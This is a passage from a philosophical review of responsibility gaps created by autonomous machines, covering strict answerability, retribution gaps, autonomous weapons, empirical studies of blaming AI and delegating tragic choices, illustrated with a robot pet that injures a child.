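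The argument is stronger for Tesber than for the robot pet. Tesber registered the man and drove over him anyway, while Matthias does not say whether the robot noticed the child. If it did not, the collision shows no more about its attitude to children than a woman stepping on your foot shows about her attitude to you when someone has pushed her. The account must also distinguish machines from animals, since a cat that knocks a vase onto a baby has no desire for the good either, yet few people would call it ruthless.

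Altehenger and colleagues argue that blaming the machine can have a point because people can use blame to protest against what happened, signal a commitment to certain values and start a conversation with others. But they accept that blaming the machine closes a responsibility gap only if the gap concerns responsibility in some important sense. Finding a robot blameworthy doesn't help settle whom to punish or who owes the family an explanation.

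### Kiener: answerable without fault

Kiener understands responsibility as answerability. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm if:

1. she caused the harm or contributed to it, and
2. she had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

He calls this strict moral answerability because it requires no fault. His model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. All drivers have an obligation to guard against hitting people, so this one owes the child's parents an answer. He can simply tell them that he did his best and could not have prevented the accident. Even if they already know that he was careful, they are entitled to hear it from him. He does not deserve blame if he was careful, though under strict liability in law his care would make no difference.

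Most philosophers do not recognise this kind of responsibility. Shoemaker says that the driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect his judgement. The driver sees no reason to hit pedestrians, and he has no grounds for driving differently in future.

Kiener's argument for strict answerability starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that if you have a reason to do something and do not do it, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. Parents who should have taken their children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The lorry driver took every precaution he should have, but the precautions were meant to keep people safe, and a child is dead. The next best thing he can do is acknowledge his part in the death and answer the family's questions, because dismissing it as bad luck that has nothing to do with him would be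 callous and disrespectful to them. Kiener concludes that strict answerability best explains what the driver owes, though he admits that the argument is not conclusive.

Another possible explanation is that the accident gives the driver a new duty to treat the family with respect, without making him responsible for the death. A passer-by who found the dying child and later dismissed the death in front of the parents would be callous too. Kiener says it makes no difference to his argument whether the driver's duties are old or new, but it matters here because a new duty might only concern how to behave after an accident. Still, the parents can ask the driver how fast he was going and whether he was watching the road, and they have no such claim on the passer-by. So the case supports a special duty to answer, whether or not one calls it responsibility for the death.

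### From one driver to a crowd

If the lorry drives itself, many people may meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designed software that speeds a car up when the road is clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility does not reduce the other's. This contradicts the assumption, shared by Sarma and by Tibebu and Shemtaga, that responsibility for a harm is a fixed amount to be divided among people.

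How much someone contributed can affect how strongly she is obliged to answer and whom the victims should approach first, but not whether she is answerable. Someone is not answerable for a crash if her faulty backup system would have caused the same crash but never came into operation. Testers, regulators, interface designers, safety consultants and executives can be answerable, since they are obliged to guard against crashes. Kiener therefore speaks of an abundance of responsibility.

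Kiener's argument becomes less convincing as more people are involved. It would be callous for the lorry driver to walk away, but it is not obvious that a designer who years earlier chose where to put a warning light would wrong the family by not answering them. Kiener says she would. This may be right if the light played a noticeable part in the accident, but hardly if its contribution was minute.

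The conditions make it fairly clear who is answerable in the case of the robot pet. Anyone who makes a robot that moves around a home must guard against it hitting children, so the engineers, testers and managers who contributed to the galloping are answerable even if none of them foresaw it. The parents may be answerable too, since they switched the robot on and had a duty to keep their child safe. The parents would have to answer to the child, and the company to the whole family.

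The answer is less clear if the robot starts a fire by switching on the oven to warm its battery, because it is doubtful that anyone had an obligation to guard against that. Kiener insists that the obligations concern specific types of harm, not harm in general, so his conditions might not make anyone answerable. They don't require anyone to have foreseen the particular accident, but they still require some idea of what might go wrong, so the abundance of responsibility becomes less certain as the machine's behaviour gets stranger.

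### Who steps forward?

Abundance creates a new dilemma. It is impractical to make everyone answer, but to single out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust.

In an earlier paper, *Can we Bridge AI’s responsibility gap at Will?*, Kiener (2022) instead assumed for the sake of argument that some AI systems create gaps, and asked whether people could close them just by declaring that they take responsibility. On one version, a military commander must accept in advance that she is liable to blame and punishment for whatever her autonomous weapons do. Kiener defended a milder version, on which people can make themselves answerable before or after the harm. The obvious objection is that a declaration cannot create responsibility out of nothing.

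Kiener can reply that, under strict answerability, the person who steps forward was answerable all along, together with many others, and that her declaration permits the victims to single her out without injustice. His book *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (Kiener, 2025) develops both ideas and draws on legal parallels, including states' waivers of immunity.

If the robot company's head of safety volunteered to answer for the injury, the family would have someone to question. But this solution depends on a volunteer, and the dilemma remains if everyone at the company waits for somebody else.

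### Is an answer enough?

The family would learn what happened, hear the company acknowledge its part and perhaps receive an apology. If the questioning revealed that someone had been careless, they could blame that person. Kiener argues that a gap exists only where responsibility is needed but absent, since nobody speaks of a responsibility gap in the movements of the planets. Once there is a fair and workable practice of demanding answers, he sees no further need for blame unless the answers reveal a fault. He challenges those who believe in gaps to say what else is missing.

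Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that blame expresses condemnation, gives people an incentive to prevent harm and helps victims obtain compensation. If everyone was careful, though, there is nothing to condemn, and the company can owe compensation without deserving blame. Losing the incentive is more serious, because a company that can satisfy the family with a polite letter has little reason to pay for more testing. It has much more reason if its engineers must explain to the parents, in person and in detail, what they tested and what they left out. Kiener's proposal therefore needs to overcome the distance between employees and victims that Vallor and Vierkant describe.

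With that condition met, answerability gives the family most of what they could fairly ask for when nobody is at fault. It does not satisfy any wish they may still have to see someone suffer for the injury.

### Facts or concepts?

The dispute is partly about concepts. Matthias, Tigard and Kiener could agree about everything that happened in the apartment, agree that nobody deserves blame and that the company should explain itself, and still disagree about whether there is a responsibility gap.

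Himmelreich and Köhler's proposal to choose the concept of responsibility that serves us best is attractive here. A narrow concept with strict conditions of control and knowledge protects innocent people when we are deciding whom to punish. Kiener's broader concept is better for learning from accidents and treating victims with respect. The choice depends partly on evidence about whether demands for answers make companies more careful. It also has a moral limit, because calling a careful engineer "responsible" cannot make it fair to punish her.

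Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) traces the disagreement to an older one about reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. On one view, people are responsible because they meet certain conditions, and resentment is fair only if they do. The other view, which goes back to P. F. Strawson's work in 1962, starts with the practice of responding to one another, and being responsible means being a proper target of those responses. Matthias reasons in the first way, arguing that people lose responsibility when the machine removes their control. Tigard is closer to Strawson. Oimann and Tollon conclude that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility rather than in the technology.

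This explains why the two sides so often misunderstand each other, but it does not settle the robot pet case. Strawson's approach also allows excuses, since resentment normally fades when we learn that the person we resent was pushed. Even a philosopher who starts from the practice must decide whether "the robot taught itself to gallop" is an excuse of that kind.

Veluwenkamp's two replacement concepts, difficulty in finding out who is to blame and badly distributed control, can mostly be applied without answering this question. The family may be unable to find out who at the company decided to let the gait vary, and better records would help. Control was also badly distributed, whether or not anyone was at fault. The engineers could have capped the robot's speed but were not in the apartment, and the parents, who were, did not know its gait could change. A speed limit and a clear warning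 would have corrected this.

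## If nobody can fairly be blamed, why would that matter?

Suppose everyone took due care over the robot pet, the company has answered the family's questions, and nobody deserves blame. Something may still be wrong if the family or the public wants someone to blame and there is no one. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher argues that this will happen increasingly often. Königs thinks a gap confined to such cases is not much to worry about.

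### The retribution gap

Retribution is punishment that people receive because they deserve it, in proportion to their guilt. Danaher's argument about it has six steps.

1. When an agent causes a morally harmful outcome, people want to blame and punish that agent or whoever is in charge of it. Many moral and legal philosophers think they are right to want this.
2. As robots take on more activities, they will cause more harm of this kind.
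3. People will therefore want to punish robots, or the people who make and program them.
4. Neither the robots nor their makers will usually deserve it.
5. If people are looking for someone who deserves punishment and no such person exists, there is a retribution gap.
6. Wider use of robots will therefore create retribution gaps.

The evidence for step 1 is psychological. People will pay to punish someone who breaks a group's norms, and punishing activates reward circuits in the brain. They also tend to set the punishment by how blameworthy the offender is, even when they say they favour deterrence. Step 2 can hold even if robots are no more dangerous than people, because even very safe robots will cause more harm than robots do now if there are many more of them.

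Step 4 adapts Matthias's argument. A robot lacks the intentions and the sensitivity to moral reasons that would make it guilty. Its makers usually neither intend the harm nor recklessly risk it, and any guilt they do have is too slight to match a death or a serious injury. Danaher also thinks that retribution requires gross negligence or worse, not just ordinary negligence.

Danaher's gap is therefore different from Matthias's. If the robot pet's engineers were careless, there is no responsibility gap, but there is a retribution gap if the family wants a harsher punishment than the engineers deserve. Danaher does not deny that machines can leave nobody responsible, but the problem he identifies is the mismatch between the punishment people want and what anyone deserves. Unlike Matthias, he does not say that the gap urgently needs filling.

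Compensation does not close the gap. The law can fairly make a manufacturer pay regardless of fault, but it can't fairly send an innocent engineer to prison. Danaher considers making senior managers answer for their robots as commanders answer for their troops, but he cites the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita as a warning. The Americans executed Yamashita, a Japanese general, for his troops' war crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of the crimes.

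A believer in retribution could say that nothing is missing, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher agrees, but thinks that the mismatch has three social implications:

- **Scapegoating:** people may punish someone who does not deserve it, and manufacturers may design robots that draw the blame onto themselves.
- **Distrust of the law:** if courts keep finding nobody to punish, people may lose respect for them and take revenge on their own.
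- **An opening for reform:** opponents of retribution may find it easier to argue for a system that aims at reducing harm.

Only someone who favours retribution has reason to regret the last of these. The first is easy to imagine. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at Waymo's self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. Revenge may not have been the motive, but if it was, the attackers targeted a company that had nothing to do with her death.

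### Is the wish to punish justified?

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, describes Kraaijeveld's reply to Danaher as a debunking argument, one that undermines a belief by explaining where it came from. On this account, anger at wrongdoers probably evolved because punishing them discouraged harm and helped people cooperate. It would have evolved whether or not anyone truly deserves to suffer, so the feeling that someone deserves it is poor evidence that they do.

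If this is correct, it weakens the claim that people are right to want retribution. But the retribution gap requires only that people want it, and they may still do so. Learning where their anger comes from is unlikely to calm the injured child's parents, though it would give them a good reason not to act on that anger.

Gogoshin also doubts that the debunking argument answers Danaher's worry about trust in the law, and thinks Königs answers it better. Königs points out that courts can punish careless people to deter others, which may satisfy the public even though it is not retribution, but this helps only if somebody was careless.

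### Do people want to punish machines?

Danaher suspected that people would mostly blame a robot's makers. But *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) reported two studies in which the 3,559 participants wanted to punish automated agents, even though they did not think the agents had any mental states. The participants doubted that punishment would deter the machines or achieve retribution, and they did not want to give machines the assets or independence that legal punishment would require. According to *Till I can get my satisfaction*, a review of such research by Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), the participants thought that reforming the machine was all punishment could do.

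What people say about punishment may differ from what they do. In an older experiment that Ungless and colleagues describe, a computer program gave people an unfair share of some money. They gave up part of their own reward so that the computer would get less, and later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested Danaher's hypothesis with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. The participants read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory. Its pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. For some participants, the pilot was an experienced human, and for the others it was an AI system that could make its own decisions. All the participants then rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were, from 1 to 7.

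Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. Even so, the AI's average rating was above the midpoint of the scale. Participants held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI, by between 0.58 and 0.73 standard deviations. The average for pilot and general together was about the same whether the pilot was an AI or a human, so only the distribution of responsibility changed.

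This supports Danaher's claim that people look for someone to hold responsible, but the experiment did not measure whether participants wanted to punish anyone. The bombing was also a deliberate war crime, unlike a robot pet running into a child.

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) measured punishment by letting participants spend their own money to punish someone who had acted selfishly after receiving advice. The participants' perceptions differed depending on whether the advice came from an AI or a human, but their spending did not. They could punish only the person who made the decision, so the experiment does not show whether they would have paid to punish the AI.

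For the robot pet, the most relevant evidence may be *The Double Standard of Ownership*, whose participants never blamed property that acts on its own more than they blamed its owners. This suggests that people would blame the parents at least as much as the pet. But the same article notes that people often blame self-driving cars more than they blame humans for similar accidents. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* suggests that machines may become convenient targets because blaming them doesn't carry the same risk of accusing an innocent person.

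These findings support Danaher's fear of scapegoating more than his fear that people will find nobody to blame. If the family is content to blame the robot, the company may avoid questions it ought to answer.

### When does a gap arise?

Königs begins with an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle. Once she sends it out, she cannot control it or predict precisely what it will do. She makes no effort to anticipate or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. Königs says she is to blame because she was negligent. She would be even more to blame if she had known the risk was high, or had wanted people to get hurt.

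A responsibility gap can therefore arise only if the harm is not due to carelessness or malice. Königs thinks this leaves believers in gaps with a dilemma. They could say that the vehicle's autonomy excuses even the negligent engineer, but that is very implausible. Otherwise, they have to say what it does excuse, which must be something people would deserve blame for if an ordinary machine had caused the harm, but not if an autonomous one had.

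Suppose the company that made the robot pet took every reasonable precaution, including months of tests, and the pet still learned a new gait that knocked a child over. An ordinary robot would have moved like that only if someone had programmed it to or built it badly, and the same tests would probably have revealed the problem. But the tests could not reveal a gait that the pet had not yet learned. The same care can therefore be enough to avoid blame for a learning robot but not for an ordinary one.

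Königs could reply that it is careless to sell a robot whose behaviour the company cannot test in advance. That is often true of a toy, but it is less convincing for Matthias's lung cancer system, because patients may be worse off without it. Responsibility gaps should therefore occur mainly when a machine is useful enough to justify a risk that nobody can remove.

### Would people stop taking care?

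The most common worry about gaps is that manufacturers will become careless if nobody can justly hold them responsible. Königs considers three things that might keep them careful:

- **Blame:** careless people still deserve it, so they still have a reason to avoid it.
- **Moral liability:** careless people still owe compensation, and blameless people may owe it too.
- **Punishment:** courts can still justly punish carelessness and malice, including war crimes that people commit with autonomous weapons.

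The threat of blame is meant to make companies careful, so it has worked if the robot pet's makers escape blame because they took due care. But a company that only wants to avoid blame has no reason to do more than due care requires. It would have a reason to do more if it had to pay for every injury.

A more serious difficulty, which Köhler also faces, is that nobody may yet know what due care requires. Königs admits this but argues that someone is still responsible, even if we can't tell who. He is right, but the distinction makes little difference to incentives. An engineer who expects that nobody will be able to show she was negligent has almost as little to fear as one who cannot be negligent. Clear testing standards would help more than an argument about whether responsibility gaps exist.

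Königs also considers whether a gap is bad simply because it frustrates people's desire to blame somebody. He finds it odd to wish there were more guilt in the world just to satisfy that desire. He seems right in the case of the child's family, since it is surely better if nobody was careless. But his point does not address Danaher's worry about what frustrated people might do.

### Must someone be responsible for deaths in war?

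Sparrow's main argument against autonomous weapons rests on the ethics of war rather than on incentives. As Königs quotes him, it is "a fundamental condition of fighting a just war" that someone can be held responsible for the enemies killed in it, especially civilians. Sparrow gives two reasons. First, the rule that soldiers must distinguish legitimate from illegitimate targets assumes that we can say who is responsible for attacks that break it. Second, if nobody accepts responsibility for the decision to kill people, we treat them "like vermin". The second reason is powerful, because a civilian's family could reasonably feel insulted if an army told them that their daughter was dead and that no one had to answer for it.

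Königs replies that the usual rules of war require armies to attack only military targets, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and use the least harmful means. Whether a weapon meets these conditions does not depend on anyone being responsible.

Sparrow may be right that the rules of war need responsible people, but it doesn't follow that someone must be to blame for every wrongful death. A landslide that buries only soldiers does not obey the rules, because the rules are addressed to people. By contrast, people choose, test and send out an autonomous weapon, and the rules can apply to them. They can follow the rules conscientiously even if the weapon later makes a mistake for which nobody is to blame.

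On respect, Königs argues that saving even one life matters more than sending a respectful message, and that what counts as disrespectful is partly a convention, which people can change. Armies could also show respect in other ways, such as monuments or a minute's silence. The best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, and this might require autonomous weapons.

The last point is good if the weapons do kill fewer civilians. The monuments are less persuasive, since a minute's silence means little from a commander who refuses to explain what happened. Kiener's answerability would do more for the family, because an officer who isn't to blame for the death can still explain why the army used the weapon and what precautions it took.

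### Is a harmless gap a contradiction?

Champagne's charge of contradiction does not touch Königs, whose definition does not require a gap to be bad. But Champagne has two further arguments.

One argument is that if it is good to be able to assign responsibility, it must be bad to be unable to, but this does not follow. It is good to have a prison when there are dangerous criminals, but it isn't bad for the prison to be empty because nobody has committed a crime. Similarly, being unable to blame anyone is bad only if someone is guilty.

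The other concerns the negligent engineer. Königs wants her to do more to foresee and limit the harm, but Champagne says nobody can do this with a truly autonomous robot. He compares such robots to a revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, loaded with little cowboys who decide for themselves where to fly. But a police officer who knew this and fired the revolver in a crowded street would be reckless. Champagne himself says we can choose not to release such robots, and if so, we can blame people who release them carelessly.

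He also restricts responsibility gaps to machines with something like free will. By that standard, the robot pet probably doesn't create a gap, since it galloped because its engineers had built it to improve its own performance.

### Are some gaps welcome?

In his paper on tragic choices, Danaher goes further than Königs and argues that some responsibility gaps are good. A choice is tragic if fulfilling one moral obligation means sacrificing another. For example, a doctor has two patients, aged 80 and 50, and can save only one. She may have good reasons to save the younger patient and still feel that she has failed the older one.

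Danaher takes this idea from Bernard Williams, who compared such conflicts to conflicts of desire. If you discover that your wedding was on a Saturday, you stop believing that it was on a Friday. But if you want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and choose Aruba, you may still regret missing New York.

People can cope with a tragic choice by persuading themselves that there is no real conflict, leaving the choice to someone else, or making it themselves and living with the result. Leaving it to someone else usually just moves the distress to that person. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatising material so that other people do not have to. A machine feels no distress, so Danaher thinks that it can take over some tragic choices with less distress overall. The benefit is lost if people insist on tracing the choice back to a human and blaming her for it,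 so he says that they should leave the responsibility gap open in such cases.

He limits this argument to tragic choices and reliable machines, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions. The argument gives no reason to welcome a gap in the robot pet case, because choosing between a child's safety and a longer battery life is not a tragic choice.

Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating does not reduce people's responsibility. If a hospital's managers let a machine decide how to divide the budget, they are as responsible for the result as if they had decided it themselves. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even if the outcome is regrettable, as when two farmers let an arbitrator divide a field. He adds that it is often unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice in the first place.

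That is reasonable, but it also weakens the case for using a machine. If the doctor does not deserve blame for the older patient's death, people can refrain from blaming her. The machine might still spare her some distress, but somebody has to decide how it should weigh one patient against another, and that decision may be just as painful.

Danaher concedes that programming a machine can make such trade-offs more explicit, and suggests that a system that hides them may sometimes be better. Hiding them has serious drawbacks. The older patient's family could reasonably ask why the hospital let him die, and nobody could tell them. Organisations could also more easily blame a machine for choices that were never tragic. Danaher wants open discussion before anyone delegates a choice, but a trade-off is hard to discuss properly if the system is meant to conceal it.

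### Can anything replace blame?

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Its main example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He could not steer, but he is responsible because he knew about the risk and chose to drive. The chapter draws the same conclusion about the owner of a self-driving car and the commander who uses an autonomous weapon.

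This driver, like the drunk driver who can no longer brake in time, is responsible because of an earlier choice he controlled. The example therefore does not show that control is unnecessary. The chapter also accepts that there may be a gap if the consequences are unforeseeable.

According to the chapter, if there were a gap, other practices could serve two of the purposes of holding people responsible. One is prevention, and a programmer can often correct a faulty system even when nobody can fairly be punished. The other is affirming the victim's dignity, which a funeral also does. In the case of the robot pet, the company could change the software and do something for the child that shows he matters.

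But the company needs a reason to make the correction, and kindness will not satisfy parents who suspect that somebody was negligent. These substitutes are good enough only after someone has properly investigated whether anybody was to blame.
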